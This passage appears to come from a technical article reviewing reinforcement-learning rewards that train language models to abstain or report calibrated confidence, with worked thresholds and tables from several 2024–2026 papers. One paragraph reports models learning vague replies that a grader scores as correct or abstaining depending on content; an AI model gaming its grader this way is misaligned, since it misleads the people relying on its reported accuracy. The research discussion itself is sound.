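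The last row is harder to defend. Qwen-3-4B lost 11.8 points of correct answers to avoid 5.5 points of errors, a poor exchange when the two count equally. It scored worse than the untrained model on the scale used to train it. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, though, so chance alone can move a percentage by ten points, and I would put little weight on any one of their figures.

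### Turning the price up and down

A developer setting a three-value reward scale has only one number to choose, because shifting or rescaling all three rewards together doesn't change an ideal agent's behavior. Varying that number covers every attitude to errors that such a scale can express.

Mohamadi and colleagues fix the reward for a correct answer at 1 and for abstaining at 0, and vary the penalty for an error, lambda. Jha and colleagues fix the reward for a correct answer at 1 and for an error at −1, and vary the reward for abstaining, r. On their scale, the confidence threshold for answering is (1 + r) / 2, which corresponds to a lambda of (1 + r) / (1 − r). For example, an abstention reward of 0.3 is equivalent to a lambda of about 1.86.

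In their main experiment outside logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with its own lambda, on 3,994 MATH problems and tested them on 2,538 others. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, is the number of correct answers lost since the row above divided by the number of errors avoided.

| Lambda | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
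|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 9 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 7.6 |

The five models form a frontier, since none has both more correct answers and fewer errors than another. The first step along it removes nearly half the errors and loses fewer than one in a hundred correct answers. Each later step loses several correct answers for each error avoided, so it is worth taking only for a user whose lambda is higher than the number in the last column.

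By that test, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 doesn't improve the score, even when each error is scored as −2. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same when they scored every model under every penalty. The model trained with the penalty used for scoring did best in three cases out of five, and a model trained with a similar penalty did best in the other two. They also used the test problems to pick each model's best checkpoint, which slightly inflates all five models' scores.

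The pattern was sharper on the logic puzzles, in which some islanders always tell the truth, others always lie, and the model must work out who is who. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B solved 84% of the puzzles and got about 15% wrong. With a lambda of 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got at most 3% wrong. With a lambda of 10, it abstained on 97% of even the easy puzzles early in training, but by the end it abstained on only 10% of them while still declining nearly all the hard ones. With a lambda of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

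These models learned, in part, to give up before reaching the token limit. A response that ran past 4,096 tokens received half the penalty for an error, and before training the model overran on about 90% of the hard puzzles. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 of the later abstentions and found that 59% cited effort or time, with phrases like "This is taking too long". That's a legitimate reason to abstain when the limit is real. But it means the threshold applies to the chance of finishing correctly within the limit, so a longer limit would change which puzzles are worth attempting.

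High error penalties reduce the share of questions answered most where the model is weak. On MedMCQA, Qwen3-1.7B answered 54% of the questions at a lambda of 1, 21% at 2 and 7% at 5, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 59% to 87%. At a lambda of 10, where the threshold for answering is 91%, it answered fewer than 1%. Similar figures on MedQA, a set of longer clinical questions that it had not trained on, suggest that the abstention wasn't specific to one format.

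Mohamadi and colleagues suggest elsewhere that a lambda of 100 might suit medical diagnosis. The threshold for answering would then be 99%, so a model whose most trustworthy 7% of answers are right 87% of the time would answer nothing. That may well be the correct outcome, but it's worth knowing before training that a penalty based on the harm of an error can produce a model that never answers.

Jha and colleagues' sweep over the abstention reward shows a similar trade on the same medical exam questions.

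| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: abstained | Accuracy when answering | Qwen-3-4B: abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 50% | 6.5% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 71% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | – | 41% | 82% |

Neither model abstained in the first row, as the arithmetic predicts. A blind guess among four options already meets the 25% threshold, so abstaining is never the better choice at that setting. In later rows, Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% between two neighbouring settings, while Qwen's rises gradually.

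Wei and colleagues also tried three abstention rewards on CRAG. They concluded that 0 is best, because a negative reward led to more errors and a positive one to too many abstentions. But they measured this with a penalty of 1 per error, equal to the credit for a correct answer, which is the same weighting that an abstention reward of 0 implies. Raising the abstention reward to 0.5 cut correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5% and errors from 19.4% to 15.8%, so 0.5 is better than 0 if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.7 times the credit for a correct answer.

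### Where the abstentions fall

A model could meet a developer's target for abstentions by declining the wrong questions. Mohamadi and colleagues checked for this by looking at how the unpenalized model did on the problems that each penalized model usually declined. The MATH model with a lambda of 1 usually declined 154 problems. The unpenalized model got 34% of its answers to those problems right, compared with 88.5% on the full set, so the penalized model had mostly abstained where an answer was likely to be wrong.

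The model with a lambda of 10 usually declined 878 problems, and on those the unpenalized model was right 75% of the time. A user of the more cautious model therefore misses many correct answers. With that penalty, declining is still better on average, because 75% is well below the 91% threshold for answering.

### Abstentions to reward, and a grader to trust

Before Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems, the model output "I don't know" 0.03% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it. With so few abstentions to reinforce, the trained model never abstained, though its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

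Jha and colleagues then tried teaching the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, by having it imitate a set of answers in which a random 30% were "I don't know". After both steps, the model gave 35% correct answers, 26% wrong answers and 39% abstentions. They count this as a success, since errors were half those of the untrained model and accuracy was only about ten points lower. The result looks much worse next to that of reinforcement learning alone, which gave 66% correct and 34% wrong answers. Adding the imitation step removed 8 points of errors but also 31 points of correct answers.

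The random labels may be part of the trouble. Kang and colleagues had tried something similar on TriviaQA and found that a model trained with randomly placed "I don't know" labels abstained about as often on questions it knew as on questions it didn't. Surprisingly, placing the labels on questions the model gets wrong worked no better in Jha and colleagues' experiments. Granite abstained in about 60% of its responses after that first stage, and Jha and colleagues believe the model never recovered. On the medical questions, a model prepared this way abstained between 4% and 8% of the time whether abstaining earned −0.5 or 0.1, so the reward for abstaining had hardly any effect in that setting.

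The price also depends on the grader. Wei and colleagues used a language model to judge answers, and when they replaced it with a fixed matching rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. They attribute this to the language model's finer judgement of partly correct answers. The threshold formula suggests how the damage could arise. If a grader accepts only a fraction a of correct answers, the chance of being paid for an answer is a × q, and answering is worthwhile only when

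q > t / a

where t is the threshold that the developer intended. With a price of 1 and a rule that recognizes half of all correct answers, q would have to exceed 100%, and the best policy is never to answer. The same rule with a binary reward would slow the training down but give the model no reason to stop trying.

Graders also make mistakes in mathematics. Mohamadi and colleagues found that 10% of the MATH answers marked wrong for their unpenalized model differed from the reference only in notation. For the model penalized with a lambda of 5, the share was 21%. As the penalty removes real errors, grading mistakes make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

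### One model, one attitude to risk

A sweep over lambda lets the developer choose a model from measured results instead of guessing how a training run will turn out. For example, it can show that a lambda of 5 reduces correct answers on MATH by 7 points and eliminates most of the coverage on medical questions.

Each of those models still has one fixed tolerance for risk. On MATH, the model with a lambda of 1 had an average reward over all problems of 0.82 when the penalty for an error was 1, and 0.23 when it was 10. The model with a lambda of 10 averaged 0.62 and 0.39, respectively. A student who wants a hint and an engineer who will act on the result need different models, and neither can adjust the one they have. "I don't know" doesn't help them, because the model gives the same reply whether its confidence was 5% or just below the threshold.

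Mohamadi and colleagues tried to get around this by training one model on all five error penalties, drawing one at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 points across the range, compared with 34 points across the five separate models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the model trained on all five. The mixed training seems to have mostly taught the model to act as if the penalty were always the average.

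Keeping all five models works better. The most cautious one tries each problem first, and if it abstains, the problem goes to the next most cautious, down to the one that always answers. On MATH this chain got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the unpenalized model got 91.1% right with ten times as many queries. The chain also provides some of the information about confidence that "I don't know" leaves out, since an answer from the most cautious model is more reliable than one that only the last model would give. But its errors rise back to 10.0% because the last model answers everything. Stopping before that model leaves 88.5% correct, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% unanswered.

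A developer could instead train one model to state its confidence and apply whatever threshold a user wants afterwards. Mohamadi and colleagues built a version of this to compare with their own models, each trained with a fixed penalty for errors. The confidence model matched theirs when the penalty was zero but fell behind as the penalty rose. At a penalty (lambda) of 10, both approaches kept errors below 3%, but the model trained with that penalty got 63% of the problems right and the confidence model 43%. The fixed-penalty models did better on the task they were trained for, but each penalty required a separate training run.

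## The case for a scale that varies with the question or the stakes

Some researchers let the rewards vary within a single training run instead of fixing them in advance. One approach adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question according to how often the model gets that question right. Another states a required confidence in the prompt and sets the penalty for a wrong answer to match, so one model can serve both a student who wants a hint and an engineer who will act on the answer.

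The argument for the first adjustment, tying rewards to the model's knowledge, is that training on a fixed scale may not produce the behaviour the scale implies. An ideal agent would not need the adjustment, because under a fixed scale it would already answer easy questions and decline hard ones.

### Rewarding abstention only where every attempt fails

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found such a failure when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, with the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Abstentions rose quickly and accuracy fell. In the run with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on everything. All the responses in each group then received the same reward, so learning stopped.

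They blame groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. In these groups, abstentions get a positive advantage under any reward scale that gives more for abstaining than for an error. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention are of this kind, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to answer.

Their remedy is a reward that depends on whether any of the eight responses to a question is correct.

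| Group | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct response | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct response | – | +1 | −1 |

The first row is a binary reward, and the second rewards only abstention. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this table and half use a plain binary reward, which produces no update for groups without a correct answer. In the second stage, every question uses the table. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reinforce. Using the table for every question in both stages gave 36.0% correct answers, compared with 42.7% for the mixture.

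The next table compares the finished models with models trained on the static ternary reward. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. The last column, calculated from the results, is the number of correct answers gained for each extra error.

| Model and test | Static: correct | Static: wrong | Varying: correct | Varying: wrong | Correct answers gained per extra error |
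|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 34.9% | 11.5% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 1.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 61.4% | 6.3% | 67.9% | 8.6% | 2.8 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 3.4 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 71.9% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 9.0 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 11.9% | 5.1% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 39.2% | 8.6% | 51.7% | 17.4% | 1.4 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 25.2% | 7.0% | 43.0% | 21.8% | 1.2 |
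| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 83.6% | 8.2% | 87.2% | 10.5% | 1.6 |

The varying reward produced more correct answers and more errors than the static reward in every row. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer earns, the varying reward scores higher in seven of the eight rows. That is a strong result, because the static models were trained on exactly that scale. But a user who minds an error three times as much as they value a correct answer should prefer the static model in six of the rows.

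The method also depends on the training questions. Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time. Few groups then lacked a correct answer, so the model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

When one language model sorted responses as correct, wrong or abstaining, training encouraged vague replies that the grader could count as correct if they contained the answer and as abstaining if they didn't. Gao and colleagues therefore first search for phrases such as "I don't know" and grade only the responses without one.

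*BAPO* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for information, also delays the reward for abstaining. Early in training, the reward is off unless abstentions become too rare. Once accuracy levels off, the reward applies mainly to questions on which the model's responses have become similar. If none of the responses sampled for a question is correct, the procedure can sample again before giving up on it.

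### An abstention reward of 1 − 2p

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, gradually lower the reward for abstaining as questions get easier for the model. They start from the ternary scale with an error penalty of 1, and argue that its fixed reward of 0 for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. They propose a reward of 1 − 2p instead, where p is the share of attempts in a group that are correct. Abstaining then earns 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

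However, this doesn't change which option is better. An attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so the gap between abstaining and attempting is

ternary reward: 0 − (2p − 1) = 1 − 2p

new reward: (1 − 2p) − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − 2p)

Both gaps are positive when p is below one half and negative when it is above, so the threshold is still 50%. The new reward only doubles the gap. The ternary scale already accounted for difficulty through the average reward for an attempt.

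Doubling the gap can still affect training, and in GRPO it has a side effect. Suppose a group has one correct response, five wrong ones and two abstentions, so p is 1/6. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.67 also raises the group's mean and standard deviation, which reduces the advantage of the correct response. Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. They solve it by first computing the ordinary ternary advantages and then adding 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention.

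| Response | Count | Advantage, ternary reward | Advantage, 1 − 2p as the reward | Advantage, 1 − 2p added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +2.12 | +1.54 | +2.12 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | +0.71 | +1.15 | +1.37 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.71 | −0.77 | −0.71 |

The addition never reverses the direction of an update, because 1 − 2p has the same sign as the advantage an abstention already has under the ternary reward. That advantage is positive exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones.

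The methods were compared on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Its main measure, abstention F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. Compared with the ternary baseline, putting 1 − 2p into the reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 points and raised F1 by 0.15. The arithmetic is sound, but each figure comes from a single training run, so neither difference is convincing evidence of coupling.

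The evidence for adding 1 − 2p afterwards is also weak. The addition gave a better F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets and better accuracy on 11 of 24. According to the paper's abstract, the method has the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the main results it ranks first alone in one category for Llama and two for Qwen. Weighting the addition by 0.3 made both F1 and accuracy much worse, while weighting it by 0.5 or 1 did not. This looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the weight.

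### Token probability as a measure of confidence

A model's token probabilities supply another estimate of what it knows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, use them to train models that answer from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. They take confidence, c, to be the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The rewards for answering are

correct: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c)²

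wrong: −1 − 0.5 × c²

so an error at 90% confidence costs about 1.41 and one at 30% confidence about 1.05. The squared terms come from the Brier score. A model gains nothing by lowering its confidence and guessing, because every error still loses at least 1.

The squared terms also raise the threshold for answering. If abstaining earns 0, a model whose confidence matches its accuracy should answer when its chance of being right is above 56%, compared with 50% on the ternary scale. The threshold is about 59% for a model that is always 90% confident.

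The abstention reward varies as well. The training procedure counts the correct and wrong attempts in a group and estimates the probability, Q, that the model's true accuracy on the question is below one half. Abstaining then earns

0.5 × (2Q − 1)

Before any attempts, the estimate treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After one failed attempt, Q is 0.75 and the abstention reward is 0.25. After seven failures without a success, the reward is close to its maximum of 0.5. Pan and colleagues' formula would give abstaining the full reward of 1 after a single failure, so this version relies less on small samples.

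Zhang and colleagues report that their method had higher precision, meaning accuracy on the questions the model answered, than the static ternary reward on all three test sets with both models. The shares of correct and wrong answers, calculated from their averages, differ more between the two models.

| Model | Static ternary: correct | Static ternary: wrong | Varying reward: correct | Varying reward: wrong |
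|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 42.2% | 20.3% | 36.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3% | 22.9% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

With LLaMA, the method lost one correct answer for each error it avoided, and a larger fixed penalty might have done the same. With Qwen, it produced more correct answers and fewer errors. Removing either the confidence term or the varying abstention reward lowered average precision by only 0.7 to 1.6 points.

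Token probabilities are a rough guide to whether an answer is true, since they also depend on how predictable the wording is. Before training, LLaMA's accuracy on Natural Questions rose with its confidence, but many wrong answers had confidence above 0.8. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 32 percentage points. After training, the gap was 19 points on Natural Questions and still 35 on the multi-step questions of HotpotQA.

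### What eight samples can show

A handful of responses gives a noisy estimate of what a model knows. If the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 17% chance that all eight attempts will fail, and Gao and colleagues' table will then reward abstaining. With four attempts, the chance is 41%. In their experiments, reducing the group from eight responses to four cut correct answers from 42.7% to 32.2% and raised abstentions from 40.6% to 56.8%. Increasing the group to 16 made little difference.

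The opposite mistake is likely on multiple-choice questions. Eight blind guesses among four options include at least one correct answer 90% of the time, so the table would usually penalize a model for admitting it was guessing. A single wrong answer graded as correct has the same effect on its whole group.

The size of the group also sets the threshold, though no one chose it for that purpose. Suppose the other seven responses to a question all attempt an answer, each with probability q of being right. Abstaining earns 1 if all seven fail and −1 otherwise, while attempting earns 1 with probability q and −1 otherwise. Abstaining therefore has the higher average reward when

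(1 − q)⁷ > q

which holds when q is below about 20%. For groups of four the threshold is 32%, and for groups of 16 it is 13%.

These thresholds move during training. When the other responses attempt an answer only half the time, they are less likely to include a success, and the threshold in a group of eight rises to 31%. When they attempt one only a quarter of the time, it rises to 44%. The more a model abstains, the more the table rewards abstaining, which could recreate the trap the table was meant to avoid. The first stage of training presumably helps by keeping attempts common.

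Gao and colleagues argue that estimating the model's knowledge during training keeps up with its changing ability, which a list compiled beforehand cannot do. However, this makes the reward less stable. Pan and colleagues warn that if the starting model is confident but often wrong, the training signal may fluctuate sharply at first.

### The threshold in the prompt

Sampling can estimate how likely an answer is to be right, but not how much an error would matter to the person asking. A threshold in the prompt can convey this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B already abstains more as the threshold in its instructions rises. Training could make a model follow such instructions more closely.

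Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics with a threshold t drawn at random for each problem and stated in the prompt. They used the wording and scoring that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for benchmarks. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold. It abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds make the optimization too noisy.

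Mohamadi and colleagues found that their single model responded only weakly to five stated penalties, and suspected that one model lacks the capacity for every attitude to risk. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak response to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Take a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers. After the division, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each error −0.58, whether an error costs 0.1 or 9. In general, if a share s of the group gets the higher of two rewards, the advantages are

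higher reward: +√((1 − s) / s)

lower reward: −√(s / (1 − s))

and the rewards themselves have dropped out. Only a group with correct, wrong and abstaining responses can carry information about the size of the penalty. Such groups were rare in He and colleagues' training and became rarer. Doubling the group to 16 responses didn't solve the problem.

*EchoSpec* (2026), a paper on training search agents, independently proves the same result for groups of errors and abstentions. With an error penalty of 0.1, ordinary GRPO raised abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. At that penalty, the threshold for answering a question known to be answerable would be only 9%, so almost any reasonable attempt would have been worth making.

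### Equivalent thresholds with different weights

He and colleagues subtract the group's mean but leave out the division. The size of the penalty then affects training, and so does the way the developer writes the threshold. Two scales with the same threshold t are

unbounded: 1 for correct, −t/(1 − t) for wrong, 0 for abstaining

bounded: 1 − t for correct, −t for wrong, 0 for abstaining

The second is the first multiplied by 1 − t, so an ideal agent makes the same choices under both.

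| Threshold | Unbounded: correct | Unbounded: wrong | Bounded: correct | Bounded: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.85 | 1 | −5.67 | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| 0.90 | 1 | −9 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

The difference appears when one batch mixes prompts with different thresholds. On the unbounded scale, the gap between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer is 1.11 at a threshold of 0.1 and 10 at a threshold of 0.9. The same mix of correct and wrong answers can therefore produce updates nine times as large at the higher threshold. On the bounded scale, the gap is always 1. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the threshold is 0.85, answering loses 1.67 on average on the unbounded scale but only 0.25 on the bounded one.

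Wu and colleagues used a third version in their mathematics, which gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. This is the bounded scale doubled, with 2t − 1 added to every entry. If training only subtracts the group's mean reward, the added constant cancels and the updates are twice those of the bounded scale. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so all three versions produce the same advantages.

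The model did not train well on either scale in the table alone. On the unbounded scale, it learned to distinguish thresholds fairly early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. On the bounded scale, it barely distinguished them. He and colleagues therefore multiply the unbounded rewards by (1 − t)^b and raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which shifts the rewards from the unbounded scale to the bounded one.

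The case for this schedule is weaker than the case for dropping the division. With b kept at 0.5, the thresholds separated only after about 400 steps, but the finished model missed its accuracy targets slightly less often, and by less, than the model trained with the schedule. He and colleagues, who ran each setting only once, preferred the schedule because it did better when the model had to answer every question, though most of that difference came from one small set of competition problems.

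### Following the target

They trained Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, half from mathematics and half from HotpotQA, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. Each prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was at least a given target. The target was 0 in one prompt in ten and up to 0.9 in the others. At a target of 0, abstaining earned no more than a wrong answer.

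Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a binary reward, a static ternary reward or Wu and colleagues' method behaved almost the same whatever the target. A 4-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to adjust how often it abstains to suit the target, though its accuracy of about 81% fell short of the 90% requested.

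He and colleagues tested finer control on two years of AIME problems, using targets 0.01 apart and 1,024 samples per target. Abstention rose steadily with the target, and at low targets the model removed many wrong answers while losing few correct ones. The trend continued up to 0.95, beyond the targets used in training.

The target-trained models largely kept their general ability. With a target of 0, the smaller model answered 57.4% of all questions correctly, compared with 58.2% for the same model trained with a binary reward. The larger model answered 64.1% correctly, compared with 64.0% with a binary reward. Both target-trained models lost about two points on HotpotQA.

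Recall of obscure facts was much worse. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the larger model got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. Averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9, its accuracy when answering fell 36.8 points short of the target. A model that ignored the target and answered everything with 8.3% accuracy would fall short by 37.5 points. The trained model abstained much more than the binary one, but it seems to have been poor at choosing which questions to decline. He and colleagues acknowledge that the largest gaps are on knowledge tests such as this one.

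They also compared their models with ones trained to state a confidence, which a program then checks against the target t. Both kinds scored 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention, averaged over targets. The models that stated a confidence scored higher at the smaller size (0.235 to 0.214) and lower at the larger (0.236 to 0.261). Their stated confidences always came in steps of 0.1, so a user who asked for 85% got the same answers as one who asked for 90%.

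## The case for scoring stated confidence

In He and colleagues' comparison, when models stated a confidence, a program decided whether to withhold their answers. Some researchers think all training for abstention should work this way. The model answers every question and states a probability that the answer is right. "I don't know" isn't an option, so it earns no reward. The user then discards answers whose stated probability is below whatever threshold suits the task.

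When a model states its confidence, the developer no longer has to guess how much an error will harm users, because they can decide for themselves whether to use an answer. For example, a student can consider an answer marked 40%, while an engineer can ignore it. Getting an informative number is difficult, because a model that isn't rewarded for honesty could write "95%" after every answer.

### Why squared error favours an honest report

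A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if no report scores better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It measures error, so training subtracts it from the reward.

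Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The last column of the table uses the plain difference between c and y instead of its square.

| Stated confidence | Squared error if right | Squared error if wrong | Average squared error | Average plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

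The average squared error is lowest at the honest report of 70%. The plain difference looks just as reasonable, but it is not proper, because a model does best under it by claiming certainty. If q is the true chance of being right, the average squared error is

q(1 − q) + (c − q)²

The penalty for misreporting confidence is (c − q)², which is zero only when c equals q. It is small when the misreport is small, so a model that overstates its confidence by five percentage points loses only 0.0025.

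### Averaging over every threshold

This score has a close connection to the ternary scales. On the bounded scale that He and colleagues used, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. Any answer therefore earns y − t. Suppose a program shows the answer whenever the stated confidence c is above t and otherwise abstains. Instead of picking one t, the developer can average the score over all values of t from 0 to 1. Only thresholds below c contribute, so the average is

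∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = yc − c²/2

Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and (y − c)² works out to y − 2yc + c². The average can therefore be written as

½ [y − (y − c)²]

The bracketed expression is a binary reward minus the Brier score. A developer who uses it trains the model for users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward after their attempt to put random thresholds in the prompt failed. They also proved that averaging over unevenly spread thresholds still gives a strictly proper rule, as long as every part of the range has some weight. A developer who picks a scoring rule is therefore making an assumption about users' thresholds, and implicitly choosing error penalties. The Brier score corresponds to an even spread, in which half the users have a threshold below 50%, meaning a lambda below 1, and only a tenth have a lambda above 9.

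The choice of scoring rule matters most at high confidence. Under the Brier score, reporting 99% when the truth is 95% adds 0.0016 to the expected penalty, the same as reporting 54% when the truth is 50%. Yet someone who relies on the 99% will meet five times as many errors as they expected. The logarithmic score's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this rule, the 99% report adds about 13 times as much to the expected penalty as the 54% one. Wu and colleagues tried a version of the logarithmic score by concentrating the thresholds near 0 and 1.

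### Scoring words instead of numbers

People seldom talk in percentages, and a program can't directly score "I'm fairly sure". In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), an early attempt to train calibrated wording, Band, Li and colleagues instead scored the predictions a reader made from the text. They called a text linguistically calibrated if it lets its readers make calibrated predictions about related questions. They first taught Llama 2 7B to write passages with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". During reinforcement learning, a second model read each passage and gave probabilities for possible answers to a question. The first model's reward depended on how well those probabilities scored against the true answer.

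The resulting model was better calibrated than models tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This approach can score hedged prose whose confidence a single number can't express, but the reward depends on how the simulated reader interprets the text. If the simulated reader takes "probably" to mean 90% and real people take it to mean 65%, the model learns to write "probably" when it is 90% confident, and people will think it is less confident than it is.

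### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied the averaged reward to models that reason before answering. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

y − (y − c)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25. At 0%, both earn nothing. A model that reports its true probability q of being right earns q² on average. This reward rises with q, so the best policy is to give the most likely answer and report its true probability.

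Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained one set of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model often had incomplete evidence. They trained another set of models on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. For comparison, they trained models with a binary reward and asked them to state their confidence only at test time.

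The calibration error in the table is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged across ten bands of answers grouped by stated confidence. "Other tests" are test sets from outside the training subject.

| Trained on, tested on | Correct: untrained | Correct: binary | Correct: RLCR | Calibration error: untrained | Calibration error: binary | Calibration error: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
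| HotpotQA, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, mathematics | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other tests | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduces accuracy and removes most of the calibration error on the training subject. On other subjects, about half of the untrained model's error remains, which is still a lot. An error of 0.21 means that stated confidence and accuracy differ by 21 percentage points on average.

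The paper's abstract states that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the table supports this only outside the training subject. On HotpotQA and on mathematics, the binary reward lowered the calibration error, probably because the model's accuracy rose closer to its high stated confidence. The model trained on HotpotQA put nearly all its confidences between 90% and 100%, and its calibration error of 0.37 is what a model with 63% accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that the same habit made the binary model look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% right.

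A separate measure, AUROC, captures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidence values would score 0.5. On HotpotQA, the binary model scored 0.50 and RLCR 0.69. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had a fairly low calibration error of 0.09, but its AUROC was only 0.58. A user who set a confidence threshold for that model would often discard right answers and keep wrong ones.

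### Where the improvement comes from

The reward seems to matter more for calibration than the written analysis. Asking the binary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its average response from 249 tokens to 113, compared with 92 for the binary model.

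A developer could also keep the binary reward and train a second model to judge the first one's answers. Damani and colleagues tried this with a judge of the same size. In mathematics, the judge matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and separated right from wrong answers better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR did better on HotpotQA and the other tests, and it needs only one model. RLCR caught up with the judge in mathematics after brief training to imitate analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy on the other tests then fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then submitted an unrelated number. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

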